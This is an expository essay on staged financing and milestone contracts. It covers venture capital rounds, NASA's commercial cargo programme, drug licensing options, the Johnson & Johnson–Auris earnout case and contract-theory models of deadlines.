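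Tranches also protect the founder, because the contract fixes the price before the fund gains leverage over her. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, looked for evidence of this in the documents of 290 German companies that raised 464 rounds between 1991 and 2004, so they did not depend on what founders remembered. They drew the companies at random from those whose investors had received support from KfW, a state development bank. They sorted the financing into milestones alone, separately negotiated rounds alone, and mixtures of the two.

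Contracts fixed more terms in advance when the founder could expect to be in a weak bargaining position once the money ran out. A founder with other investors waiting needs this protection less and can negotiate later. Contracts could fix only so much, however, because the parties can write milestones only for development whose steps they can predict. A founder with a very new technology and no alternative investors therefore most needs a price fixed in advance but is least able to describe what she must achieve to earn it.

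Another argument for bringing in a new investor depends on the newcomer's ignorance. Gebhardt (2006), in *A Soft Budget Constraint Explanation for the Venture Capital Cycle*, quotes an entrepreneur who thought he needed $8 million to overcome a technical hurdle but received $2 million. The company succeeded with the smaller sum, and he later said that with $8 million he might never have got his engineers "to drop their pet projects".

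In Gebhardt's model, a well-informed fund may be unable to set such a limit. Suppose the founder spends a year on pet projects and the product makes no progress. The fund saw what she did, so it has learned nothing bad about the product, and paying for another year is still a sensible investment. She can foresee this, and if the likely payoff is modest, she may prefer to idle and keep her company a year longer. A new investor sees only the lack of progress, assumes that she tried, concludes that the idea is bad and refuses to pay. When the next round depends on a new investor, she therefore works on the product, because idling would end her company.

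Gebhardt argues that this is why venture funds raise a fixed amount and do not reinvest their profits, because a fund that cannot afford the next round has to leave the decision to somebody else. Fluck and colleagues give similar advice, but they want the new investor to know as much as the first fund, whereas Gebhardt wants it to know less. One reason for the difference is that Gebhardt lets the founder propose the terms of each contract, which rules out the squeeze that worried Fluck and colleagues. An informed new investor is the better remedy when the first fund is powerful, but a less informed one may be better when the first fund is too willing to keep funding the company.

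New investors do not remove the founder's temptation to focus on passing the next gate instead of improving the product. Bienz and Hirsch cite theoretical work by Cornelli and Yosha in which an entrepreneur threatened with closure makes the company's results look better than they are.

### Companies that run out of money too soon

A start-up that depends on new investors may not find any, even if its project is good. Economists call this financing risk. In *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, a University of Cambridge working paper, Parry (2025) estimates that about 40% of American start-ups that raised their first venture money between 2005 and 2015 closed although continuing was worthwhile, an error at the gate known as premature termination. He also estimates that, at any moment, 23% of viable start-ups are looking for money, and 12% of start-ups with money left from their last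 round should already have closed. Keeping those start-ups open is the opposite error, inefficient continuation.

No database records whether a closed company was worth continuing. Parry therefore builds a model of how companies raise money and chooses its settings so that it reproduces the funding records of real companies. He then counts the closures in the simulated market, where he knows the reason for each one.

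In the basic model, every project costs a constant amount per year and eventually succeeds or fails, but the fund cannot see which. Founders report success at once because they want the payoff, but hide failure because they like running their companies. A failed company therefore keeps spending until the round runs out, then closes because new investors can recognise a failed project. A company whose outcome is still unknown when the round runs out looks for a new fund, and may close before it finds one.

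The length of the runway, the time a round is meant to last, affects both errors. Write κ for the yearly rate at which outcomes arrive, *p* for the chance of success, ρ for the yearly discount rate, and ω for the yearly rate at which money runs out, so that the average runway is 1/ω years. Hidden failure then raises the expected cost of funding a company, compared with a fund that could stop as soon as the project failed, by the fraction

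κ(1 − *p*) / (ρ + ω)

In this made-up example, a project takes four years on average to show its outcome (κ = 0.25) and succeeds one time in five. The discount rate is 5%, and four out of five companies that look for a new round find one before they close. The model's equations give the following results.

| Average runway | Extra cost from hidden failure | Funded companies that have already failed | Newly funded companies that will close with the outcome still unknown |
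|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19% | 17% | 44% |
| 2 years | 36% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 years | 52% | 38% | 21% |

A short runway wastes little money on failures, but the company must look for investors several times, and with these figures each search has a one-in-five chance of failing. A longer runway reduces the number of searches but wastes more money on companies that fail. Funds that expect money to be scarce choose longer runways. Parry's example is Sequoia, a large venture firm, which advised its companies during the 2008 crisis to raise as much as possible. He also estimates that funds extend the runway beyond the length that would minimize the cost of hidden failure, so some money is wasted on failures while some companies still can't find investors.

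The same logic lets him infer the causes of a financing pattern from the data. Scarce money leads to fewer rounds, spaced farther apart, while riskier projects and ones that show their outcomes sooner lead to different patterns of number, size and spacing. He fits the model to funding and exit records that run to the end of 2022. The version he estimates divides development into several hurdles and allows other firms to buy a company before it has a finished product. Although every company in the model starts out identical, the model reproduces the spread in the number of rounds, the time between them, the rate of spending and the time to a sale or listing.

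A good fit doesn't prove that the model identifies the right reason for each closure. The model counts a company as closed too early if it closes before its uncertainty is resolved, so it treats a company that has not yet failed outright as worth funding. Real investors often turn a company down because of discouraging but inconclusive signs, such as a trial customer who stopped returning calls. Some of those refusals are sound, and the model is likely to count at least part of them as the market's failure to match a good company with money, which would make the 40% figure too high.

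To keep the model solvable, Parry also assumes that every round requires a new fund, though in practice existing investors often invest again. It is hard to judge how much this distorts the 40% figure, because the fitted value for how easily companies find money may already reflect some of the help that existing investors give.

About half of the prematurely closed companies would have failed even with unlimited patience from investors. When Parry's simulation removes the two frictions, hidden failure and the difficulty of finding investors, the share of companies that reach a successful sale or listing rises from 30% to 50%. No fund could achieve that in practice, because founders would still know more than their investors. The 40% counts companies over their whole lives, while the 12% counts only those with money in the bank at a given moment, so one error is not necessarily more than three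 times as common as the other.

Staging hurts long projects most, and this finding probably depends least on the exact percentages. A project that needs ten years must pass more rounds than one that needs three, and each round brings another chance of finding no investor. A company that no larger firm is likely to buy early has no alternative if it finds none. Parry estimates that without the frictions the share of software and internet companies among American venture-backed start-ups would fall from 61% to 53%, and the share of science-based companies would rise by the same amount. Staging does little harm to a product that can be proven in a year, but the investor's limit on loss can stop a new material or a new source of energy from being finished.

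## NASA's cargo spacecraft: payment by milestone

In 2005 NASA had to set up a long project of a kind poorly suited to venture funding. It planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010, which would leave the International Space Station about 40 metric tons short of the supplies it needed between 2010 and 2015. NASA budgeted $500 million for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a project to help private companies develop rockets and spacecraft that could carry cargo.

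The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, audited the project in *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009). In August 2006 NASA chose two companies by competition, offering up to $278 million to SpaceX, then a four-year-old firm with about 180 employees, and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler, which had a partly built reusable rocket. Both signed Space Act agreements, which are not procurement contracts and so fall outside most federal purchasing rules. The companies had to raise money of their own, but they would own the vehicles and could sell flights to other customers. NASA planned to buy cargo flights in a second phase, after the companies had demonstrated the vehicles.

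### What counted as a milestone

NASA's *Space Act Agreement* (2006) with SpaceX gave each milestone a date, a fixed payment and success criteria. Design reviews also had entrance criteria, mostly documents that SpaceX had to hand over beforehand. For a critical design review, the last check before a company starts building, SpaceX had to supply build specifications, test plans and hazard analyses seven days ahead. The review board then had to conclude, among other things, that the detailed design should meet the requirements with adequate margins and acceptable risk.

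After a milestone, NASA had 30 days to accept or reject the result. If it accepted, SpaceX sent an invoice and NASA paid within another 30 days. If they disagreed about whether SpaceX had met the criteria, the dispute went up through their managers to a senior NASA official, whose written decision was final for the agency.

The parties amended the agreement in February 2008, which raised the number of milestones from 19 to 22. These are seven of them:

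| Milestone | Due | Payment | What SpaceX had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project management plan | September 2006 | $23.1 million | A briefing on schedule, financing and risks |
| 4. Financing round 1 | March 2007 | $10 million | A bank statement with the new money on it |
| 5. Requirements review for the second flight | March 2007 | $31.1 million | A feasible and complete set of requirements |
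| 12. Multi-engine test | September 2008 | $22 million | Several rocket engines firing together |
| 13. Critical design review for the second and third flights | December 2008 | $25 million | A detailed design ready to build |
| 17. First demonstration flight | June 2009 | $5 million | A launch that met its goals, and a report |
| 22. Third demonstration flight | March 2010 | $5 million | A trip to the station and back |

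Some of this evidence is much firmer than the rest. A bank statement is hard to dispute, but words like "adequate" and "acceptable" leave a review board plenty of discretion. Because the financing milestones required outside investors to put their own money into the company, NASA could also use their judgement, much as a venture fund uses a new investor's.

NASA paid for each phase only after accepting its results, so the company financed the work until then. But NASA did not own the vehicle, and a completed design review was worth nothing to NASA if the vehicle never flew. If NASA stopped the project, it would therefore lose everything it had paid so far.

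NASA placed few limits on what the companies did. It had a seat on each review board, but SpaceX needed its consent only for design choices that affected the station or the carrying of NASA astronauts. SpaceX also didn't have to open its accounts to NASA for audit. The rules were much stricter near the station, where a mistake could destroy property NASA already owned. Before a spacecraft could dock, it had to pass three rounds of review by the station's safety panel and meet every technical requirement for visiting vehicles.

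### Stopping Rocketplane Kistler

Rocketplane Kistler's K-1 rocket had been in development for more than a decade. A business plan appended to NASA's *Space Act Agreement* with the company describes the hardware as 75% complete by weight. The company earned a total of $32.1 million, with $7.3 million for its programme plan, $7.3 million for a first round of private financing and $17.5 million for a requirements review.

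The next milestone was a second financing round, due in February 2007 and worth $7.5 million. The company needed about $500 million of private capital in total and struggled to raise it. According to Berger's *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately* (2007), it missed a renegotiated deadline in May and then missed the critical design review of its pressurised cargo module. NASA sent a formal notice of breach on 7 September, which started a 30-day clock, and ended the agreement on 18 October. In a statement published by SpaceNews, NASA said that the unspent $174.7 million would go to a new competition. The competition opened within days, and about four months later NASA awarded $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established maker of rockets and satellites.

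Kistler appealed within a day of the decision. Berger's *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement* (2007) reports that the company's lawyer called the termination arbitrary and asked NASA either to reconsider or to pay $10 million for progress towards the unmet milestones. Under the agreement, a company terminated for missing a milestone had no claim to further payments, and NASA's liability for any termination was capped at the value of the next milestone, $7.5 million. Kistler also could not take the dispute to GAO, which normally handles disputes over government contracts. NASA ran the new competition without waiting for the appeal.

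Several things made it easy for NASA to stop. It had paid nothing in advance, so it had no money to recover, and it had an immediate use for the unspent money. SpaceX had met all six of its milestones by then, so the project would continue without one company. NASA also expected the shuttle to keep flying until 2010. Both sides could see that the financing had not arrived, whereas they might have argued for a long time over the quality of a design.

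Even so, eight months passed between the original financing date and the termination, and the programme's manager said NASA had given the company "every opportunity to succeed". The termination also delayed NASA. Orbital started about 18 months after SpaceX, and NASA officials partly blamed this late entry for its slow start on the systems for approaching the station. The K-1 might have flown if investors had been more patient, so the termination may have been premature.

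### Paying for reviews before flights

By June 2009 NASA had paid SpaceX $234 million of the $278 million, and the company had not yet launched its new rocket, the Falcon 9. About $176 million of that was for reviews of plans, requirements and designs, $30 million was for raising private money, and $28 million was for two engine tests. The three demonstration flights together were worth only $15 million.

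One weakness of the original schedule was that it had no separate hardware test before the first flight. The 2008 amendment put $42 million into engine firings, a communications unit for the station and a cargo test, and the share of the total paid for reviews fell from 82% to 69%. GAO approved of the new tests, and SpaceX's engines passed theirs on time. But the amendment also cut the payment for the flights from about $19 million to $15 million.

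Other agreements divided the money differently. Kistler would have earned $60.6 million, 29% of its total, for three flights. When NASA ended Kistler's agreement in October 2007, it had paid Kistler 16% of its total and SpaceX 34%. If NASA had been forced to drop SpaceX that month, it would have lost $95 million, about three times what it lost on Kistler. Orbital's agreement left the least money for the end. By May 2011 the company had received $157.5 million of its $170 million without launching anything, and the payment for the demonstration flight was $2.5 million.

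Passing a review was also limited evidence that a vehicle would work. NASA paid SpaceX $25 million in December 2008 for the critical design review of the second and third flights. Six months later, GAO reported that the company would have to change the design of the spacecraft's thruster valves before the third flight. GAO also noted that SpaceX completed its first 14 milestones on time, but some of those due dates came from the amended schedule. The 2006 agreement set the readiness review for the first flight for February 2008, and SpaceX had still not held it in June 2009. GAO relied on NASA's decisions about whether companies had met their milestones and did not check them independently.

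A small company may need early payments to build a rocket, although economic theory often favours withholding the reward until the work succeeds. The first milestone looks like an advance. SpaceX earned $23.1 million for hosting a kick-off meeting, presenting its plan and answering questions, and NASA promised to accept the result within 5 days and pay within 15. Paying this way probably kept SpaceX's engineers at work, but it also weakened the link between the money and a working vehicle.

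SpaceX's incentive to fly therefore came mostly from outside the agreement. A resupply mission under the later contract was worth about $133 million on average, compared with $5 million for a demonstration flight, and SpaceX also had private customers for the Falcon 9. The company had told NASA in its proposal that it already planned a spacecraft for astronauts and that NASA's money would speed up the work. NASA was relying on these wider ambitions, since one stated purpose of COTS was to create a market in which others could buy flights too. A strict limit on the aims of SpaceX, the agent, would have worked against NASA, the principal.

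### Buying the service before the test

NASA originally meant to buy cargo flights only after companies had demonstrated them. Its selection statement, quoted in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing briefing paper *NASA's Commercial Cargo Providers* (2011), made the purchase conditional on a capability being "successfully demonstrated". But in December 2008, two years before the first demonstration flight, NASA signed resupply contracts with both companies, SpaceX for 12 missions at about $1.6 billion and Orbital for 8 missions at about $1.9 billion.

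NASA had few alternatives by then. The shuttle was due to retire in about two years, and the government's replacement, which NASA had once planned to use as a back-up for cargo, had slipped to 2015. A Russian cargo ship took 24 to 30 months to build, and the European and Japanese agencies had no plans to make vehicles beyond those they had already promised. NASA had scheduled the two companies to fly 14 of the last 19 cargo missions up to 2015. If their vehicles were still not ready in 2011, the station would no longer be able to support a crew of six.

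NASA still had a formal option to abandon. It could end a COTS agreement over a missed milestone, withhold payments under the resupply contracts, and keep an unsafe vehicle away from the station. But using any of these rights had become far more damaging. The $278 million ceiling on SpaceX's agreement did not limit the larger loss NASA faced if the vehicles failed to arrive, which was the use of a station that had cost about $31 billion to build.

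In March 2009, SpaceX missed its first milestone, the readiness review for the first flight. NASA asked why and watched the company closely. The delay was much less serious than Kistler's lack of financing, and nothing in GAO's audit suggests that SpaceX deserved to lose its agreement. Still, once the resupply contracts were in place, an outsider could no longer tell whether NASA continued the agreement because SpaceX was doing well or because NASA could not do without the company.

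By May 2011 NASA had paid the companies $466 million under the resupply contracts, and neither had reached the station. The payments were for milestones towards future missions, and included $280.7 million to Orbital, which had not yet launched its rocket. NASA officials described the companies as "too important to fail". The agency also asked Congress for $312 million to speed up development and reduce risk, which would raise the original COTS budget by 62%. The added tests and reviews increased SpaceX's milestones from 22 to 40 and Orbital's from 19 to 31, and each company could earn another $128 million.

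The later purchase changed the earlier phase. Orbital had agreed to demonstrate the delivery of unpressurised cargo, which rides outside the cabin. The resupply contract covered only pressurised cargo, so in March 2009 NASA and Orbital replaced the demonstration and delayed it by three months. The change was sensible because testing the wrong service would have taught NASA little. But the demonstration should have decided whether NASA bought resupply flights at all, and instead the purchase determined what Orbital would demonstrate.

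NASA had some protection. It had two suppliers with different rockets, so the failure of one would not have ended all deliveries. The resupply prices were fixed, and a company had to deliver the cargo to earn full payment for a mission. However, NASA bore the loss of any cargo destroyed in a failed launch.

### Flights, delays and the final bill

SpaceX flew its first demonstration on 8 December 2010, 27 months after the date in its original agreement. Its Dragon capsule circled the Earth twice and came down in the Pacific, where SpaceX recovered it. The company then asked to combine the other two demonstrations, and it launched the next Falcon 9 on 22 May 2012, according to NASA's final report, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014). The first visit to the station had been due in September 2009. By late 2013, NASA could report that SpaceX was the first commercial company to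 resupply the station and that Orbital had reached it from a new launch site in Virginia.

Delays like these cost NASA money outside the COTS budget. Congress authorised two extra shuttle supply flights in 2008, and a third in 2010 to give the companies more time. On the committee's figures, the shuttle programme cost $3 billion a year for four missions, or $750 million each. That average overstates the cost of adding one flight to a programme already running, but it is close to NASA's entire spending on COTS. Fixed milestone payments protect the principal from the agent's cost overruns, but the principal must still cover its own costs while it waits.

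NASA spent about $800 million on COTS, according to an article on Fandom, which hosts fan-written encyclopaedias. The article says that NASA's final report considers the project an unqualified success. The article also compares the $800 million, which bought two new rockets and two cargo spacecraft, with a traditional $12 billion cost-plus contract for Orion, NASA's own capsule. This comparison makes COTS look better than it should, because NASA designed Orion to carry astronauts, including on a return to the Moon, which is harder than delivering supplies. The $800 million also excludes the companies' own investment, which was a large part of the idea.

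The price of the service looks less favourable. NASA estimated that delivering a pound of cargo cost $26,770 under the resupply contracts and $18,149 on the Russian ship. The committee divided total cost by the mass delivered and got $21,268 a pound for the shuttle and about $39,700 for the resupply contracts. These figures are also rough, because they leave out development costs and assume that every shuttle flew with a full 16 tons. Overall, NASA probably developed the vehicles cheaply, but the evidence does not show that the deliveries were cheap.

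NASA's later programme for carrying astronauts also paid by milestone. The 2006 agreements had included a priced option for crew flights. SpaceX offered three more demonstration flights, ending with a crewed visit to the station in April 2012, for $308 million, but by mid-2009 the COTS office had received no money for crew transport. The separate crew programme that followed had spent $1.1 billion on Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada by 31 August 2013, through Space Act agreements and ordinary contracts, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Boeing won a contract worth $4.2 billion in September 2014, according to Universe Today's *NASA Orders First Ever Commercial Human Spaceflight Mission from Boeing*. That price is not directly comparable with the 2006 option, because the contract covered more, including the manufacture of the capsule, but the gap illustrates how hard it is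 to price a later phase in advance. SpaceX first carried astronauts to the station in 2020. Boeing's capsule took its first crew there in 2024 but returned without them.

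## Drug licensing: options and milestone payments

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before anyone may sell it. Regulators already require these trials, so a company that pays for another firm's medicine can use them as its tests, whereas NASA had to write its own for spacecraft that nobody had built before. Small biotechnology firms often develop a drug through the early trials but cannot afford the later ones. A larger company can pay such a firm for an option to license the drug, which lets it take over development or sale after an agreed phase.

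### Trial phases as gates

Phase I gives the drug to a small group of people, mainly to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. Phase II is the first test of whether it works. Phase III repeats that test on many more patients. If the results are good, the company applies for approval from the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

These phases make good gates because the company's trial plan for each one states in advance what researchers will measure, in how many patients, and what result will count as success. The FDA reviews the plan and later the data, so a buyer does not have to rely on the seller's word. The early phases also cost the least.

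But the FDA decides only whether a trial may go ahead and whether the finished drug may go on sale. The firm decides whether a drug with mediocre early results deserves another trial. Firms also stop trials for reasons unrelated to the science. *Pharmaceutical Probability of Success*, a review of published estimates, reports that commercial reasons, such as a company trimming its list of projects, affected as many as a third of the trials that ended early in Phases I and II between 2005 and 2010.

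Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease. The last column below shows the product of the report's success rates.

| Step | Programmes that succeed | Chance of approval on entering this step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50.5% |
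| Application for approval | 91.8% | 91.8% |

According to In Vivo, Citeline's magazine, the overall success rate had been 7.9% three years earlier. IQVIA (2026), another data company, found that success rates were steady but development times were as long as at any point in the past decade. All such figures are rough. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, note that earlier analyses put the overall rate at 10%, and criticise biases in the method of multiplying the success rates of successive phases.

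### An option on a lung drug

In August 2026 Mereo BioPharma sold an option on its drug alvelestat to Sentynl Therapeutics, an American subsidiary of Zydus Lifesciences. Alvelestat treats lung disease caused by an inherited lack of the protein alpha-1 antitrypsin. According to Pharma Focus Europe's *Mereo BioPharma and Sentynl Therapeutics Sign Option and Licence Agreement for Alvelestat*, two Phase II studies had already shown that it works. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Mereo BioPharma Enters Option and License Agreement with Sentynl Therapeutics for alvelestat* (2026) gives these terms:

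| Payment | What triggers it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Option fee | The agreement itself; Mereo never has to return it | Reported without a figure |
| Upfront and research payments | Sentynl exercises the option | $40 million |
| Milestones | Regulatory progress and sales targets | Up to $435 million |
| Royalties | US sales | A double-digit percentage that varies with sales |

American Pharmaceutical Review's *Sentynl, Mereo Sign Alvelestat Deal Worth Up to $40M Before NDA Filing* describes the $40 million as a maximum, spread over the period up to the application for approval.

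Until it exercises the option, Sentynl can lose only the fee. If it does exercise it, Sentynl would get the right to sell alvelestat in the United States and to manufacture it worldwide. Mereo would keep the other markets and run the Phase III trial, which could begin in early 2027. Many options expire after a trial reports its results, but here the Phase II results are already known. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the companies will use the option period to streamline the design of the Phase III trial. The option therefore gives Sentynl time to check the plan for the most expensive trial before helping to pay for it.

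The headline value is $475 million, excluding the fee and royalties. Suppose Sentynl exercises the option and pays the full $40 million, and alvelestat has a 50.5% chance of approval, the average for a drug entering Phase III. If approval alone triggered all $435 million in milestones, the expected payment would be 40 + 0.505 × 435 = $260 million, or 55% of the headline value.

That is too generous, because some of the milestones depend on sales. The reports do not split the $435 million, so suppose that $100 million falls due on approval and $335 million on sales targets, and that approved drugs earn a quarter of their sales milestones on average:

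40 + 0.505 × (100 + 0.25 × 335) = 133

This is 28% of the headline total. If there is also a 60% chance that Sentynl exercises the option, the expected sum falls to $80 million, or 17%. Alvelestat's odds may be better or worse than average, since success rates vary a good deal between diseases.

The expected value of milestone payments depends heavily on the drug's phase of development. The same $435 million promised for a drug entering Phase I would have an expected value of at most $29 million, because only 6.7% of such drugs reach the market.

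Buyers pay little when they exercise an option compared with what they promise for later. In July 2026 the Japanese company Nippon Shinyaku exercised its option on the US rights to a drug for a very rare inflammatory disorder. This triggered a $30 million payment, with up to $650 million to follow, according to Moran (2026), *AB2 Bio triggers $30M milestone as Nippon Shinyaku takes up US option*. In April AstraZeneca exercised an option on a cancer drug from Pinetree Therapeutics for $25 million, according to BioWorld.

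### Small firms that keep weak drugs going

A small firm may have only one drug, so stopping its trials may leave the managers with nothing to manage. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested whether this affects decisions about whether to continue to the next phase. They followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. They compared established firms with early-stage firms, which had not yet successfully developed a drug.

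Early-stage firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. Worse drugs alone would not explain this pattern, because a firm with worse drugs and ordinary standards should move fewer of them into Phase II. These firms seem to have continued developing drugs they should have dropped.

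A firm with one drug might have a sound reason to be lenient, because it has no other project to move staff to. But the pattern was stronger in early-stage firms with large cash reserves, which could afford to carry on. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of these firms were reluctant to drop their only viable drug, at shareholders' expense, much as some start-up founders hide failure to keep their companies running. The study covers only cancer drugs and listed firms, and its data are more than twenty years old.

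An option gives the buyer, which has other drugs it could fund, a say in whether the drug continues. One study found that managers of mature firms with several products in development were more willing to drop unpromising ones. The buyer still has to worry that small firms will offer it the drugs they privately doubt. *A breath of fresh air* (2009) calls the evidence on this mixed. One earlier study found that licensing raised a drug's chance of success, while two others found that licensed drugs did worse than those a company had developed itself.

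### Research that a contract cannot describe

Drug companies also fund research before there is a drug to test. The contract then cannot use a trial result as a milestone, and the biotechnology firm can use the funder's money and scientists for its own projects. Lerner and Malmendier (2010), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, argue that the best contract in this case gives the funder an option to terminate, with broad rights to the research if it does, but makes the option costly to exercise.

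Suppose a drug company pays a laboratory to look for an asthma treatment. The company can see whether the laboratory is working on asthma but could not prove it in court. These made-up figures, in millions of dollars, show what each choice is worth to the company:

| | Laboratory works on asthma | Laboratory diverts the money |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 30 | 5 |
| Company terminates and takes the rights | 34 | 14 |

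If termination is free, the company terminates whether or not the laboratory has been honest, because owning all the rights is worth more than sharing a product. The laboratory therefore has no reason to be honest. If termination costs $6 million, the company continues with an honest laboratory, because it gets $30 million from continuing and $28 million from terminating. It terminates a dishonest one, because it gets $8 million from terminating and $5 million from continuing. Any termination cost between $4 million and $9 million gives the same result. The laboratory then keeps its share only by working on asthma, so the contract can hold it to that goal without describing the research.

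Lerner and Malmendier tested the argument on 580 biotechnology research agreements and found that termination options were more common where the research was hard to specify. In a 2005 version with 584 agreements, they classed research as hard to specify when it had no specifiable lead product candidate. Funders might want termination options in these agreements simply because early research is uncertain. Lerner and Malmendier reported that they could distinguish this explanation from their own by using differences in the laboratories' finances and research capacity, and in the type of funder.

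### When the buyer controls the work

In the alvelestat deal, the seller continues to run the trials. When a company instead buys the whole firm, it takes over the work, so the party that owes the milestone payments also decides how much effort goes into reaching the milestones. Deferred payments to the sellers of a firm are called an earnout.

An earnout can make a buyer abandon a project worth finishing. Suppose a project needs another $700 million and will bring in $1 billion, but the buyer owes the sellers $400 million if it succeeds. Finishing it would earn the buyer and sellers $300 million in total, but the buyer would lose $100 million after paying the sellers, so it would rather stop.

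Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. J&J paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more. These were robots and not drugs, but eight of the ten milestones were FDA clearances. Will (2024), in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge's opinion, lists them:

| Milestone | Deadline | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform robot cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal operation | End of 2021 | $400 million |
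| iPlatform cleared for four groups of harder operations | End of 2023 | $150 million each |
| Either robot cleared for a procedure inside the digestive tract | End of 2023 | $150 million |
| Monarch robot cleared for urinary tract procedures | End of 2020 | $100 million |
| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million |
| Two sales targets | Not tied to clearance | $500 million each |

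Auris had hesitated to sell because J&J was developing a rival robot, Verb, which was years behind schedule, so Auris negotiated protections. J&J had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to achieve each regulatory milestone, which the contract defined as J&J's usual efforts for a "priority medical device" of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could weigh ten factors, including safety, competition and expected profit, but could not base any decision on the cost of the earnout.

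Four days after the purchase closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan to compare the two robots. Surgeons tested both on seven operations. More than 80 Auris employees worked on the comparison, and engineers made temporary fixes to the months-old iPlatform so it could compete with a more mature machine. Both robots completed every operation, and J&J preferred iPlatform. It then added Verb's parts and more than 200 of Verb's staff to the project, although it had forecast that combining the robots would delay the launch.

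J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot was valued lower than the two separate ones. The head of medical devices replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment". In April 2020 J&J wrote the expected milestone payments down to zero, which gave it a book profit of $983.6 million. It had shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021. Auris achieved none of the ten milestones (Arnold & Porter, *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026).

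### What the courts decided

The former shareholders of Auris sued. J&J argued that it was free to manage the robots for the good of its whole business and that iPlatform had technical faults. In September 2024 the judge, Lori Will, found that J&J had broken its promise on the iPlatform milestones and the digestive-tract milestone. The only comparable priority product J&J could name was an orthopaedic robot, which had never had to compete or merge with another robot. Will considered iPlatform's faults to be expected and solvable.

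She also found fraud. J&J had told Auris the soft-tissue milestone was so certain that the $100 million was effectively an upfront payment. It did not mention that a patient had died after treatment with the J&J device the milestone depended on, or that the FDA was investigating. But she ruled that the shareholders had not proved a breach over Monarch's other clearance or the sales targets.

Will based the damages on what each milestone was worth when the companies signed. Both sides had estimated an 85% chance of reaching the soft-tissue milestone. After discounting for the time until payment, they valued its $100 million payment at an average of $60.9 million. The total award exceeded $1 billion with interest.

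J&J appealed, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed part of the decision. The contract tied each regulatory milestone to a 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA compares a device with one already on the market. In 2019 the FDA closed that route to iPlatform but left open another, called De Novo, for new kinds of device. Will had held that J&J had an unwritten duty to take the De Novo route to the first milestone. LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and the contract had left that risk with the sellers. J&J's written promise still obliged it to try for the later milestones, because a De Novo clearance would have let iPlatform serve as its own comparison for later 510(k) applications.

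The finding of fraud stood. J&J won back the part of the original award tied to the first milestone, which was $300 million according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The case ended on 26 January 2026 with an agreed judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' lawyers.

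### What a promise of efforts can secure

A clause requiring commercially reasonable efforts can stop a buyer from sacrificing the purchased project to its other interests. LeGrow held that the definition's "priority medical device" wording prevented J&J from giving the milestones lower priority whenever profit or competition favored doing so. Will noted that Delaware courts treat phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" as largely interchangeable, so sellers gain little from negotiating the adjective and more from naming the goal and the standard for comparison. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2024) reports that in 2024 the same trial court held that Alexion, a drug company, had also failed to make the efforts it owed for an earnout.

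The clause does not guarantee the result or cover a risk that the contract has left with the sellers. If the first milestone had required "FDA clearance by any route", the $300 million might well have survived the appeal. The clause also does not stop a buyer from neglecting a project in ways that are hard to prove. J&J had put its thinking about the payment in writing, and the judge had 6,209 exhibits to read. A buyer that let a project drift without writing down why would be much harder to catch, and a small firm's shareholders may not be able to pay for a ten-day trial. In this case the money came almost seven years after the deal, and the robot was not revived.

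Sellers can rely less on such clauses if they keep control of the work that earns the milestones. Mereo will lead the alvelestat trial until it ends, so Sentynl could not merge the team with a rival project halfway through. Sales milestones and royalties are harder to protect this way because Sentynl will run the American launch.

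## Contract theory: when only the worker can see progress

Most principals have no evidence comparable to the thousands of exhibits the judge in the Johnson & Johnson case could use to work out how hard the company had tried. Contract theory, the branch of economics concerned with agreements between parties with different information, studies what they can do instead. Several of its models of long projects make the same basic assumptions. Breakthroughs arrive at random, but only while the agent works. The principal pays the running costs and cannot see whether the agent is working or spending the money on something else. The agent has no money of its own, so the principal can withhold a reward but cannot impose a fine.

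Suppose a foundation pays a chemist to develop a rust-proof coating. The coating is worth $3 million to the foundation, and the laboratory costs $1 million a year to run. While the chemist works on the coating, the expected wait for the discovery is one year, however long she has already been trying. If she diverts the money to a pet project, she gets a benefit she values at $0.5 million a year, and the coating makes no progress. These made-up figures make it possible to compare the models.

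### Why a good project needs a deadline

Gates in product development and drug trials exist to stop bad projects, but the coating is a good project. A chemist who keeps working will eventually succeed, and the expected profit is $2 million, which is $3 million minus a year's costs. A foundation that could watch her would never stop the project. But the foundation can't watch her, and if it promises to pay until she succeeds, she can divert the money forever, so it needs a deadline purely as an incentive.

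Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, derive the best contract for this case before moving on to harder ones. Write P for the payoff, c for the yearly running cost, D for the yearly rate of discovery, b for the yearly benefit of diverting money, and T for the deadline. If the chemist succeeds at time *t*, she earns

b × (T − t + 1/D)

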